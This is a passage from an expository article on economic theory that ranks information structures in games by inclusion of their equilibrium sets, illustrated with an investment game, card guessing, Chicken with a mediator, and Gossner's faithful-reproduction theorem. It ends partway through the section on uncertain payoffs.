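# Ranking information structures by inclusion of their equilibrium sets

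## Information structures, equilibrium and what it means to compare them

An information structure describes who knows what in a game. It specifies the private observations that each player may receive about some uncertain fact, and how likely each combination of observations is. Examples include a forecast that every farmer in a district reads and a geological survey that only one bidder for an oil field has. Economists compare such structures to find out whether one is better to have than another. The statistician David Blackwell answered this question in the early 1950s for a person who decides alone. His answer fails for people whose decisions affect one another, because a player's information also changes how the others behave towards him.

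One way to rank information structures is to compare their whole sets of equilibria. Gossner (1997), in *Comparison of information structures*, ranked one structure above another when, in every game, the first allows all the equilibrium outcomes that the second allows. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, also compared equilibrium sets but used a different notion of equilibrium, and their ranking runs in the opposite direction. Explaining this reversal requires describing the parts of a game separately.

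### Two firms and a forecast

Two firms each decide simultaneously whether to invest in a joint project. Demand will be High or Low, with probability 1/2 each. A firm that stays out earns 0. A firm that invests alone loses 1, whatever the demand. If both invest, each earns 3 under High demand and loses 2 under Low demand.

Demand is the *state*, the uncertain fact on which payoffs depend, and the even odds are the *prior*, which both firms share. The players, actions, payoffs and prior together make up the *basic game*. Bergemann and Morris define it separately from what the firms observe, so that one can change the information in a fixed game or consider all possible games under fixed information. A *signal* is what one player privately observes before acting. An *information structure* consists of a set of signals for each player and the joint distribution of those signals given each state.

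Suppose first that the firms observe nothing. Then suppose instead that a forecaster publishes "up" or "down", is right three times in four, and both firms read the forecast. Or suppose that each firm hires its own forecaster, each right three times in four, with errors that are independent once the state is fixed. Under High demand the signals then have these probabilities (under Low demand, swap "up" and "down"):

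| Firm 1's signal, firm 2's signal | Public forecast | Private forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| up, up | 3/4 | 9/16 |
| up, down | 0 | 3/16 |
| down, up | 0 | 3/16 |
| down, down | 1/4 | 1/16 |

A firm learns the same amount about demand from a public forecast as from a private one, but the public forecast tells it more about what its partner has read. A firm that reads "up" in the public forecast is certain that its partner read "up" too, while with private forecasts it puts the chance at only 5/8.

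A strategy is a rule that assigns an action, possibly a random one, to each signal. A *Bayes Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' given his signal. In symbols, write $\psi(\theta)$ for the prior probability of state $\theta$, $\pi(t\mid\theta)$ for the probability of the signals $t$ in that state, $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff and $\beta_{-i}$ for the other players' strategies. Then for every signal $t_i$, every action $a_i$ that player $i$ takes after it and every alternative $a_i'$,

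$$\sum_{\theta,\,t_{-i}} \psi(\theta)\,\pi(t_i,t_{-i}\mid\theta)\,\Big[u_i\big(a_i,\beta_{-i}(t_{-i}),\theta\big)-u_i\big(a_i',\beta_{-i}(t_{-i}),\theta\big)\Big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

Without signals, the investment game has three equilibria. In the first, both firms invest and each expects ½·3 − ½·2 = 1/2, which is better than staying out. In the second, neither invests, because a firm that invested alone would lose 1. In the third, each invests with probability 2/3, is indifferent between investing and staying out, and expects 0.

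With the public forecast, investing after "down" loses money on average even when the partner also invests (¼·3 − ¾·2 = −3/4), so both firms stay out. After "up", joint investment gives each firm an expected payoff of ¾·3 − ¼·2 = 7/4. It is therefore an equilibrium for both firms to invest only after "up", which is worth 7/8 to each firm before the forecast arrives. It is also an equilibrium for neither firm ever to invest.

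With private forecasts, investing on "up" and staying out on "down" is still an equilibrium, but the expected payoff is lower even though each firm's forecast is no less accurate. A firm that sees "up" expects 19/16 from investing, because with probability 3/8 its partner sees "down" and leaves it to invest alone. A firm that sees "down" would expect −7/16 from investing, so it stays out. Before the signals arrive, the equilibrium is worth 19/32 to each firm, or about 0.59, compared with 0.875 under the public forecast.

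An *outcome* is a joint distribution of action profiles and states. It describes what the players do in each state but leaves out their signals, so outcomes can be compared across information structures even if the structures have no signals in common. In the good equilibrium with the public forecast, for example, the outcome puts probability 3/8 on "High, both invest", 1/8 on "High, neither invests", 1/8 on "Low, both invest" and 3/8 on "Low, neither invests".

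### Blackwell's theorem for one decision maker

If firm 2 has to invest and firm 1 knows this, firm 1 earns 3 or loses 2 from investing, depending only on demand. Firm 1 then faces a decision problem, which is a game with one player. Statisticians call the information structure in a decision problem an experiment.

An experiment with two states and two signals is a 2-by-2 matrix. The rows are the states High and Low, the columns are the signals "up" and "down", and each row sums to 1. Now let the forecast reach the firm through an unreliable messenger who, one time in four, passes on the opposite of what the forecaster wrote. The messenger is a second matrix, whose rows are the signals he receives and whose columns are the signals he passes on. Multiplying the two gives the experiment that the firm actually faces:

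$$\begin{pmatrix} 3/4 & 1/4\\ 1/4 & 3/4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3/4 & 1/4\\ 1/4 & 3/4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} 5/8 & 3/8\\ 3/8 & 5/8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix is a *garbling*, a random rule that turns the signals of one structure into the signals of another. The essential restriction is that the messenger can apply this rule without knowing the state, so he can only add noise. The firm's expected profit falls with each loss of information, from 7/8 with the original forecast to 9/16 with the messenger's version and 1/2 with no forecast.

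Blackwell's theorem generalises the pattern. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) state it for finitely many states and signals in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*. In their version, one experiment is at least as valuable as a second in every decision problem with finitely many actions if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

One direction is easy because someone who holds the original forecast can randomly garble it himself and act on the result. His best payoff with the original therefore cannot be lower than with the garbled signal. For the converse, the experiments that can be made from the first by garbling form a closed, convex set. If the second experiment lies outside this set, a hyperplane separates the two, and its coefficients can serve as payoffs in a decision problem where the second experiment gives a strictly higher payoff. Hogeboom-Burr and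 Yüksel use a separating hyperplane in the same way to partly extend the converse beyond finite spaces.

The theorem leaves many pairs unranked. One example is the 3/4-accurate forecaster and a forecaster who always writes "up" when demand is High but also writes "up" half the time when it is Low. Neither experiment is a garbling of the other, because the matrix that would turn one into the other has a negative entry in both directions, where a probability is required. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 2, the 3/4-accurate forecaster is worth 7/8 to the firm and the other is worth 1. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, they are worth 3/8 and 1/4 respectively. The better forecaster therefore depends on whether the firm loses more from missed chances or from bad investments.

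### The card-guessing game

The payoff half of Blackwell's theorem no longer holds when a second player can react. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give a small example, which they credit to Bruno Bassan and co-authors. Someone draws a card that is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 announces a guess at the colour, and Player 2 makes her own guess after hearing it. If the guesses agree, each player receives 2 dollars. If they differ, whoever is right receives 6 dollars and the other receives nothing.

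Suppose neither player knows the colour. Player 2 can copy player 1's guess and get 2 for certain, or contradict it and get 6 half the time, which is worth 3. She contradicts, and each player expects 3. If both see the card before they guess, player 2 will name the true colour whatever player 1 says, because that earns her 2 rather than 0 if he was right, and 6 rather than 2 if he was wrong. Player 1 expects this, so he gets 2 by naming the true colour and 0 by naming the false one. Both therefore name the true colour and get 2, which leaves each of them a dollar worse off for being better informed.

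The same reasoning covers the cases in which only one of them sees the card, as long as both know who has seen it.

| Who sees the card | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Player 2 only | 1 | 4 |
| Player 1 only | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the third row, only player 1 receives information, and he ends up worse off. He would rather ignore what he has seen, guess at random and collect 3 dollars as before, but this is no longer an equilibrium. If player 2 kept contradicting him, he would name the true colour and take 6 every time. She knows this, so she copies him, and each gets 2. He is worse off because she knows he is informed. If he had seen the card in secret and she still believed he was uninformed, he would have collected the 6 dollars. Her behaviour would then have been fixed, like the environment in a decision problem, and Blackwell's theorem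 would have applied to him.

Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, found that information can benefit both players, only the one who receives it, or only the one who does not, and that it can also hurt both. Exceptions include zero-sum games and a class of games, described by Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues in *Positive value of information in games*, in which more information benefits everyone.

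*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) is an early source for this observation in markets. In its model, traders exchange claims to corn that depend on which of two states occurs, and nobody can produce or store anything. Hirshleifer first assumes that all traders are identical. If one trader privately learns the state in advance, his expected utility in the numerical example rises from 9.5370 to 10.2100, or to 10.8830 if he can also speculate. If everyone learns it, expected utility stays at 9.5370, because prices move but nobody trades, and each trader consumes what he already had.

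Hirshleifer then let the traders' holdings differ, and public information made them worse off. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 sacks if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry, while another will harvest 100 if it is dry and nothing if it is wet. Wet and dry are equally likely. Before the summer they can trade claims so that each is sure of 50 sacks. If somebody announces the weather before they trade, they can no longer insure each other, and one ends up with 100 sacks and the other with none. For a farmer whose utility is the square root of his sacks, expected utility drops from about 7.07 to 5, and he would give up as much as 25 of his 50 sacks to prevent the announcement. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse traders in general would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until trade was over. He added that where people can still redirect production in response to the news,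 public information also has a benefit to weigh against the added risk.

### Ranking by inclusion

Blackwell's definition therefore has no simple repair. If "better" means that every player gains in every game, the card game alone stops full information from ranking above none. A more basic difficulty is that what a player earns under an information structure depends on which equilibrium the players reach, and the investment game had three equilibria before any forecaster appeared. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021) point out in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* that multiple solutions force theorists to work with sets, which makes quantitative comparison hard. They avoid the problem by staying with zero-sum games, where all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, so a single number per game is enough. Outside zero-sum games, one could compare the best equilibria,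 or the worst, or adopt a theory of which equilibrium people select. A ranking by inclusion instead compares the entire sets of equilibria.

Let $E(G,S)$ be the set of equilibrium outcomes of the basic game $G$ when the players have information structure $S$, for some notion of equilibrium $E$. Fix a class $\mathcal{G}$ of basic games. Then $S$ ranks above $S'$ by inclusion when

$$E(G,S)\;\supseteq\;E(G,S')\quad\text{for every } G\in\mathcal{G}.$$

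The relation is reflexive and transitive, but seldom complete. A single game can refute a ranking, but proving one requires an argument that covers every game in the class. Theorems in this field therefore resemble Blackwell's. They replace a condition on infinitely many games with a condition on the two structures alone, as garbling does for experiments.

The investment game shows how easily inclusion fails. Without signals, "both invest in either state" is an equilibrium outcome. With the public forecast it is not, because nobody invests after "down". The forecast also has an equilibrium in which the firms invest only after "up", so they invest more often under High demand than under Low. Firms that observe nothing cannot do that. Neither equilibrium set contains the other, so the public forecast and no forecast are unranked under Bayes Nash equilibrium.

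The same happens with one player. The firm with the reliable partner always invests when it has no forecast and invests only on "up" when it has one. Its optimal outcomes therefore do not nest either, although better information is clearly worth having here. Better information does enlarge the set of outcomes a single decision maker *could* bring about, both good and bad. Inclusion of equilibrium sets is therefore a different kind of comparison from Blackwell's, even in the setting where his theorem holds.

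The definition leaves four things open, and authors have filled them in differently.

**The notion of equilibrium.** Bayes Nash equilibrium takes the structure literally: the players see their signals and nothing else. *Correlated equilibrium*, which belongs to games with known payoffs, does not fix the signals in advance. It is a distribution $\mu$ of action profiles with the following property. A mediator draws a profile from $\mu$ and privately recommends to each player his own part of it, and every player wants to follow, so that

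$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\mu(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;0$$

for each recommendation $a_i$ and each alternative $a_i'$. Gossner compares structures by which of these distributions each can induce, and his main theorem ties that to whether the players can manufacture the signals of one structure out of those of the other. Bergemann and Morris use Bayes correlated equilibrium, which carries the mediator over to games with an uncertain state and lets the players observe more than the structure gives them.

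**Outcomes or payoffs.** A player's expected payoff is the average of $u_i$ under the outcome, so inclusion of outcomes implies inclusion of payoffs. The converse can fail in a given game. Without signals, the equilibrium in which the firms invest with probability 2/3 and the one in which they stay out both give each firm 0, though the observed behaviour is quite different. Comparing payoffs may be enough for studying welfare, but working with data on what firms did requires comparing outcomes.

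**Whether a larger set is better.** Gossner calls the structure with the larger sets *richer* and concludes that it can always make all players as well off as the other structure. It need not do so, because although every equilibrium outcome of the poorer structure survives under the richer one, new equilibria may appear, including bad ones, and the definition doesn't determine which one people will play. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025), which studies an oracle that shares information publicly, also treats the ability to reproduce the other side's equilibrium outcomes as dominance. Bergemann and Morris read a *smaller* set as the mark of more information, since under their notion of equilibrium every extra signal gives players further grounds to refuse a recommendation. In the card game, neither set contains the other, because the equilibrium payoffs are 3 each without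 information and 2 each with it. Both players would choose ignorance, but a ranking by inclusion can't show this.

**The class of games.** Widening the class $\mathcal{G}$ makes a ranking stronger but lets it rank fewer pairs of structures. If $\mathcal{G}$ contained only games in which each player has a single action, all structures would rank equally. An earlier version of Gossner's paper (1996) required inclusion in every compact game, which can have infinite action sets. One can also restrict $\mathcal{G}$ to games with known payoffs, where signals carry no information about the state and only help players coordinate.

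A result of Gensbittel and colleagues illustrates how much depends on this last choice. They considered two-player games with payoffs between −1 and 1 and asked how far apart the sets of Bayes Nash equilibrium payoffs under two information structures can be in any one game. The distance cannot exceed 2. For a broad family of finite structures, they proved that it is 0 if the two structures generate the same *belief hierarchies*, that is, the same beliefs about the state, about the other player's beliefs about the state, and so on. Otherwise it is 2, however slight the difference in information.

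The family consists of structures that satisfy two conditions. First, different signals must come with different belief hierarchies. Second, there must be no uncertain event for which it is always common knowledge whether it occurred. The second condition rules out the public forecast but admits the private forecasts and the case with no signals.

The proof builds a game in which player 1's equilibrium payoff differs between the two structures. It starts from a finite game, taken from earlier work, in which player 1's only reasonable action is to report her whole belief hierarchy truthfully. Two structures of this family that have different hierarchies have none in common, so her report identifies the structure. Player 2 bets, for a small stake, on which structure that is. Player 1 receives a prize close to 1 if player 2 bets on the first structure and pays a fine close to 1 if player 2 bets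 on the second. She cannot influence the bet, so the prize and fine do not change her incentives. In equilibrium she earns nearly 1 under the first structure and nearly −1 under the second.

In a game like that the two equilibrium sets are disjoint, so neither includes the other. Even a structure in which both firms privately employ a forecaster who is right 75 per cent of the time cannot be ranked against one in which the forecaster is right 76 per cent of the time. Under Bayes Nash equilibrium, with an uncertain state and every game admitted, few structures can be compared except those that differ by redundant signals, which are distinct signals that leave a player with the same beliefs at every level. Such signals give a player no new information about the state or about anyone's beliefs about it, but they can still help players correlate their actions. When payoffs are known, all signals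 are redundant in this sense.

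## Gossner's ranking of correlation devices

When all players know the payoffs, signals can only correlate the players' actions, as a traffic light does for drivers at a crossing. Gossner's ranking compares information structures of this kind, which are called correlation devices.

### Chicken with a mediator

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to yield or to dare. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used these payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

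| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without signals, the game's equilibria are its three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

Now a mediator draws one of three pairs of recommendations with probability 1/3 each: both yield, only player 1 dares, or only player 2 dares. The mediator privately tells each player only his own recommendation. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", so he gets 7 by daring and would get 6 by yielding. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare", so he expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring. Both players therefore follow the mediator, and each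 has an expected payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

No lottery over the Nash equilibria gives both players 5. The two payoffs total 9 in each equilibrium where one driver dares and 28/3 (about 9.33) in the mixed equilibrium, so a lottery over these equilibria cannot reach a total of 10.

Suppose instead that the mediator reads the whole pair aloud, so each player also hears the recommendation to the other. If the mediator announces "both yield", each player would rather dare, since he is sure the other will yield. After any announcement the two players have the same information, so in equilibrium they must play one of the three Nash equilibria. Every equilibrium outcome is therefore a lottery over Nash equilibria, and the payoffs total at most 28/3, so the players can no longer get 5 each.

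The public announcement does allow some outcomes that private recommendations do not. The players can agree that only player 1 dares after two of the announcements and only player 2 dares after the third. Exactly one player then dares after every draw, and player 1 is twice as likely to be the one. This is impossible with private recommendations. If exactly one player is to dare after every draw, then when both hear "yield", one of them, say player 2, must dare while player 1 yields. Whenever player 2 hears "dare", player 1 has heard "yield" and yields, so player 2 must dare then too. Player 2 therefore always dares, and player 1 never does. Neither way of running the lottery ranks above the other, even though the public announcement leaves both players strictly better informed.

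### Richer structures and faithful reproduction

The signals of a correlation device don't have to be recommendations. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, describe an example from Aumann's 1974 article, in which a device selects A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it selected A, and player 2 learns only whether it selected C. Aumann used this device in a game with three actions per player, where it gives each player a payoff of 5, compared with 14/3 in the best Nash equilibrium. Apart from the labels, it is the same information structure as the mediator's private recommendations in Chicken, with A corresponding to "dare" for player 1 and C to "dare" for player 2. The device's description doesn't refer to a particular game, so one can use the same device in different games and see what it makes possible in each.

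If the players may use any device, the outcomes they can reach in a given game are exactly its correlated equilibria. Forges and Ray call this the canonical representation. A mediator could replace any device by recommending the resulting actions directly. Gossner compares fixed devices, each of which usually supports only some of the correlated equilibria.

Let structure $S$ have signals $t=(t_1,\dots,t_n)$ with joint distribution $\pi(t)$, and let $S'$ have signals $t'$ with joint distribution $\pi'(t')$. Gossner calls $S$ *richer* than $S'$ if, in every game, every equilibrium outcome under $S'$ is also an equilibrium outcome under $S$. When payoffs are known, an outcome is a distribution over action profiles.

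The other definition makes no reference to games. $S'$ is *faithfully reproducible* from $S$ if all the players can compute, from their signals in $S$, new signals that reproduce what they could have received from $S'$. Brooks, Du and Haberman (2024), in *Robust Predictions with Bounded Information*, spell this out under the name "coordinated individual garbling". Each player $i$ has a private random rule $b_i(t_i'\mid t_i)$, which gives the probability that he turns his signal $t_i$ into the new signal $t_i'$. The players randomise independently of one another. Their rules must satisfy two conditions, and the *frequency condition* is that the new signals have the right joint distribution:

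$$\pi'(t')\;=\;\sum_{t}\pi(t)\prod_{i} b_i(t_i'\mid t_i)\quad\text{for every } t'.$$

The *belief condition* concerns a player who started with $t_i$ and drew $t_i'$ from it. His belief about the others' new signals must be the one that $t_i'$ alone would give him in $S'$:

$$\sum_{t_{-i}}\pi(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\prod_{j\neq i} b_j(t_j'\mid t_j)\;=\;\pi'(t_{-i}'\mid t_i')\quad\text{whenever } b_i(t_i'\mid t_i)>0 .$$

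Once a player has his new signal, his original signal tells him nothing more about the other players' new signals. When payoffs are uncertain, it must also tell him nothing more about those signals and the state jointly.

Gossner proved that $S$ is richer than $S'$ if and only if $S'$ is faithfully reproducible from $S$. Gossner circulated the theorem as a working paper in 1996 and published it in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2000.

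The frequency condition is the natural extension of Blackwell's garbling to several people, each of whom adds noise to his own signal. The belief condition has no counterpart for someone who decides alone. In a game, the other players rely on each player to act on his garbled signal, but he still remembers the original, so the equilibrium holds only if he has no reason to act on the original instead.

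Any structure can reproduce the absence of signals, because all players can discard their signals, and a player's discarded signal gives him no information about what the others are left with, since they have discarded theirs too. When payoffs are known, every structure is therefore richer than no signals, and every Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium when signals are added. (The public forecast in the investment game could eliminate an equilibrium only because demand was uncertain.) A public roll of a die is richer than a public coin toss, since the players can read odd numbers as heads and even numbers as tails. A player who sees a four knows that the others also read it as tails, just as he would know that they saw tails after a public coin toss.

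A fair public coin and a public coin that lands heads one time in three are unranked. The players randomise privately and independently, so their new signals are sure to match only if the old coin's outcome determines them. The players can therefore use a fair coin to produce public events with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, but not 1/3. Similarly, they cannot use the biased coin to produce a public event with probability 1/2.

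Suppose the mediator in Chicken announces both players' recommendations publicly. If each player disregards the other's recommendation, the frequency condition for private recommendations is satisfied. The belief condition fails because a player told to yield should think the other equally likely to yield or dare, but he has already heard which one the other was told to do.

It also fails in a case where neither player is told the other's recommendation. Suppose a mediator recommends "both yield" with probability 1/2 and each of the two pairs in which only one driver dares with probability 1/4. A player who hears "dare" again gets 7 by following and 6 by yielding. A player who hears "yield" believes that the other will yield with probability 2/3, so yielding and daring are both worth 14/3 to him and he is willing to follow. Each player expects 5.25, and their total of 10.5 is the highest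 in any correlated equilibrium of Chicken.

Players who have only the mediator with equal odds can match these frequencies if each player who hears "dare" keeps the recommendation with probability 3/4 and otherwise changes it to "yield". Each pair with one "dare" then has probability 1/3 · 3/4 = 1/4, and "both yield" has the remaining 1/2. If a player knew only that his new signal was "yield", he would put probability 2/3 on the other's yielding. But he also knows his original recommendation. If it was "yield", he puts the probability at 5/8, and if it was "dare", he is certain that the other will yield. A player who changed "dare" to "yield" would therefore get 6 by yielding and 7 by daring, so he dares, and the frequencies no longer match.

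### Why old equilibria survive

One direction of the theorem follows by substitution. Suppose that $S'$ is faithfully reproducible from $S$, and take any game and any equilibrium $\beta'$ under $S'$. Players who have $S$ can apply their rules $b_i$ to get new signals and then play what $\beta'$ prescribes for those signals. By the frequency condition, the new signals have the same joint distribution as the signals of $S'$, so the action profiles also have the same distribution.

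It remains to check that nobody wants to deviate. Consider player $i$ after he has received $t_i$ and drawn $t_i'$. If the others follow the scheme, any action $a_i$ gives him

$$\sum_{t_{-i}}\pi(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_{t_{-i}'}\prod_{j\neq i}b_j(t_j'\mid t_j)\,u_i\big(a_i,\beta_{-i}'(t_{-i}')\big)\;=\;\sum_{t_{-i}'}\pi'(t_{-i}'\mid t_i')\,u_i\big(a_i,\beta_{-i}'(t_{-i}')\big).$$

Multiplying the belief condition by the payoffs and summing gives the equality. The right-hand side is player $i$'s expected payoff from $a_i$ after receiving $t_i'$ under $S'$. Every action therefore gives him the same expected payoff as in the old equilibrium, so the actions that were optimal after $t_i'$ are still optimal. Any additional information he has in $S$ doesn't help him predict what the others will do.

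Without the belief condition, the equality would hold only on average over the original signals that lead to $t_i'$. That is enough to make $a_i$ optimal for a player who has forgotten his original signal, but not for one who remembers it.

### A game that pays for accurate beliefs

For the converse, suppose that $S$ is richer than $S'$. The players' equilibrium play in one well-chosen game then provides rules that satisfy both conditions. According to Brooks and colleagues, Gossner used a game in which players report signals and their beliefs about the others' signals. A scoring rule gives them an incentive to report those beliefs honestly.

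A scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. It is proper if a forecaster always does best by stating what he really believes. The logarithmic rule pays $\log q(x)$ to someone who submitted the forecast $q$ when the event turns out to be $x$. If his true belief is $p$, his expected loss from submitting $q$ instead of $p$ is

$$\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)\;=\;\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\ge\;0,$$

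with equality only when $q=p$. The inequality follows from the fact that $\log z$ is never more than $z-1$. For instance, the Chicken player who has heard "yield" believes that the other heard "dare" with probability 1/2. If he states 1/2, he receives $\log\tfrac12$, about −0.69, either way. If he states 4/5, he receives about −0.22 half the time and −1.61 the other half, which averages −0.92.

The proof uses a game in which each player $i$ chooses a report $t_i'$ from the signals of $S'$ and a forecast $q_i$ of the others' reports. He receives $\log q_i(t_{-i}')$, where $t_{-i}'$ are the others' actual reports. His own report does not affect his payoff.

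Under $S'$, it is an equilibrium for each player to report his signal truthfully and to forecast $\pi'(\cdot\mid t_i')$. No player gains by misreporting his signal, and the forecast is his actual belief. In this equilibrium the reports have the distribution $\pi'$, and the report $t_i'$ always comes with the forecast $\pi'(\cdot\mid t_i')$.

Since $S$ is richer, some equilibrium under $S$ has this same outcome. Let $b_i(t_i'\mid t_i)$ be the probability that player $i$ reports $t_i'$ in that equilibrium when his signal is $t_i$. These are the private random rules the definition requires. The frequency condition holds because the reports have the distribution $\pi'$. For the belief condition, suppose player $i$ sometimes reports $t_i'$ after signal $t_i$. He submits the forecast $\pi'(\cdot\mid t_i')$ with that report. Because he is playing a best response and the scoring rule is proper, this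 forecast must equal his belief about the others' reports given $t_i$. The belief is the left-hand side of the condition and the forecast is the right-hand side, so $S'$ is faithfully reproducible from $S$.

Under the logarithmic rule, a player who gives probability zero to something that then happens receives minus infinity. Payoffs are therefore unbounded, and the game falls outside the class of compact games for which Gossner stated the result. According to Brooks and colleagues, he approximated the game by compact ones, showed that the belief condition holds approximately in each, and took the limit. When the sets of signals are finite, the quadratic scoring rule, which gives a payoff of $2q(x)-\sum_y q(y)^2$, allows a shorter proof. This rule is also proper, because the expected loss from stating $q$ instead of $p$ is $\sum_y (p(y)-q(y))^2$. Its payoffs always lie between −1 and 1, so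 the argument above works directly in a compact game.

### A finite version

Even with the quadratic rule, each player chooses his forecast from a continuum. Brooks and colleagues proved the theorem for finite structures using only finite games. In their construction, a player reports a signal and may attach one of finitely many side bets on what the others report. Every bet is fair if his belief is the one associated with the signal he reports, but if he holds any other belief, at least one bet is favourable and he prefers to take it.

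A pared-down version for the mediator's private recommendations with equal odds needs only five actions per player. A player's payoff depends on his own action and on the other's report:

| Player's action | Other reports "yield" | Other reports "dare" |
|---|---|---|
| Report "yield" | −1 | 3 |
| Report "yield", bet on "dare" | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Report "yield", bet on "yield" | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Report "dare" | 0 | 0 |
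| Report "dare", bet on "dare" | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a player thinks that the other will report "dare" with probability $p$. At $p=1/2$, the three actions that include the report "yield" are each worth 1, and the others are worth less. Betting on "dare" is profitable if $p$ is slightly above 1/2, and betting on "yield" is profitable if it is slightly below. Reporting "yield" without a bet is therefore optimal only at $p=1/2$. Reporting "dare" without a bet is optimal only at $p=0$. The mediator's recommendations of "yield" and "dare" produce these two beliefs, respectively. So if the players report with the mediator's frequencies and never bet, whatever device they use must allow them to reproduce his recommendations faithfully.

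With more signals, the payoffs for the plain reports are harder to construct. Brooks and colleagues order the possible beliefs so that none is an average of earlier ones. They then use separating hyperplanes, as in the proof of Blackwell's theorem, to choose payoffs that make each report strictly better at its own belief than a report with a different belief.

Chicken itself is a much less sensitive test, because yielding is optimal for any player who believes the other will dare with probability at least 1/3. Suppose the mediator adds a hint when telling player 1 to yield, so that player 1 puts the probability of player 2 daring at 2/5 half the time and at 3/5 the other half. He yields in both cases, player 2 notices no difference, and each player's expected payoff is still 5. Yet the device with the hint is not richer than the one without it, because in the five-action game player 1 would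 bet on "yield" after one hint and on "dare" after the other. Forges and Ray mention a related observation by Bach and Perea, that a correlated equilibrium and its version with direct recommendations can produce the same outcomes but leave the players with different beliefs when they act.

Brooks and colleagues point out that neither their theorem nor Gossner's implies the other. They infer faithful reproduction from inclusion in all finite games, which is a weaker hypothesis than inclusion in all compact games. Gossner shows that faithful reproduction preserves equilibria in a larger class of games. Together, the results imply that the ranking of finite devices is the same whether one tests it on finite or compact games.

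### Whether a richer device makes players better off

The first half of the proof explains Gossner's conclusion that a richer structure can make all players as well off as the poorer one. The players convert their signals into those of the poorer structure and play as they would there, and no player gains by deviating alone. The guarantee covers only this equilibrium, and the players may end up in another.

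A public coin, for example, is richer than no device. Without a device, two players may play the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, which gives each an expected payoff of 4.67. With a coin, they may agree that player 1 dares on heads and player 2 on tails. They then never crash, but they also never both yield, and each expects only 4.5.

Private recommendations can lower payoffs further. Suppose a mediator recommends that only player 1 dare with probability 0.4, that only player 2 dare with probability 0.4, and that both dare with probability 0.2. A player who hears "yield" knows that the other will dare, so he yields and gets 2 instead of 0. A player who hears "dare" believes that the other will yield with probability 2/3, so both actions are worth 14/3 to him and he is willing to dare. Following the mediator is therefore an equilibrium, and each player expects 3.6. No correlated equilibrium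 of Chicken has a lower total payoff. This device, too, is richer than no device, and the players could get 4.67 each if both ignored the mediator, but neither can get that much by ignoring him alone.

Lagziel and colleagues object to rankings by larger equilibrium sets in general, because whoever provides information has no control over which equilibrium follows. The strength of this objection depends on whether somebody can steer the players toward a particular equilibrium. When the players all want the same thing, it is natural to assume they will look for the best one. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, therefore judge a structure by the highest equilibrium payoff it allows in such games, though they also let payoffs be uncertain. A richer device can never score lower by this measure, since the best equilibrium of the poorer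 one is still available. When interests conflict, a trusted mediator could still announce which equilibrium he intends. Forges and Ray report that in laboratory experiments where subjects were invited to follow a mediator's recommendations, a vast majority did, though it is hard to tell why. These results make Gossner's "can" more plausible where a mediator gives explicit advice. They are weaker evidence about people who only observe correlated signals and must work out for themselves how to use them.

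In some games, the choice of device does not affect behaviour. Aumann gives a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each player 1, mutual cooperation gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. If a coin toss decided who cooperated and who defected, each player would average 3. But whichever player was assigned to cooperate would gain by defecting, so both defect with any device. Forges and Ray cite similar results for more economic settings. In a market where firms with constant unit costs choose quantities and face linear demand, the only correlated equilibrium is the unique Nash equilibrium. In two-person zero-sum games, correlation cannot raise both players' payoffs, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

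A device that is not richer than another is not necessarily worse for the players, since the outcomes it rules out may be bad ones. If the mediator who sometimes tells both drivers to dare starts reading his recommendations aloud, the equilibrium worth 3.6 to each disappears, because neither will dare when he knows that the other is about to. Across all possible mediators, total payoffs in Chicken can range from 7.2 to 10.5 with private recommendations, but only from 9 to 9.33 with public announcements. Drivers would therefore prefer private recommendations if they trust their mediator to pick a good equilibrium, and public ones if they fear he will pick a bad one.

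## Nash inclusion when payoffs are uncertain, and Cherry's ranking

Players in Chicken can ignore a signal if everyone else ignores theirs. But a firm that has read a demand forecast of "down" expects to lose money by investing, so it will stay out even if it promised its partner to disregard the forecast. Ranking structures by their Bayes Nash outcomes is therefore much more demanding when payoffs depend on an uncertain state.

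### The reproduction condition with a state

Let $p_i(\theta,t_{-i}\mid t_i)$ be player $i$'s belief about the state and the others' signals after signal $t_i$ in structure $S$, and let $p_i'$ be the corresponding belief in $S'$. Each player again has a private random rule $b_i(t_i'\mid t_i)$ that turns his signal in $S$ into a signal of $S'$. The frequency condition now has to hold in each state:

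$$\pi'(t'\mid\theta)\;=\;\sum_t \pi(t\mid\theta)\prod_i b_i(t_i'\mid t_i)\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and }t'.$$

The same rules have to work in every state, because players who do not know the state cannot adjust their randomising to it. The belief condition now covers the state as well as the others' new signals:

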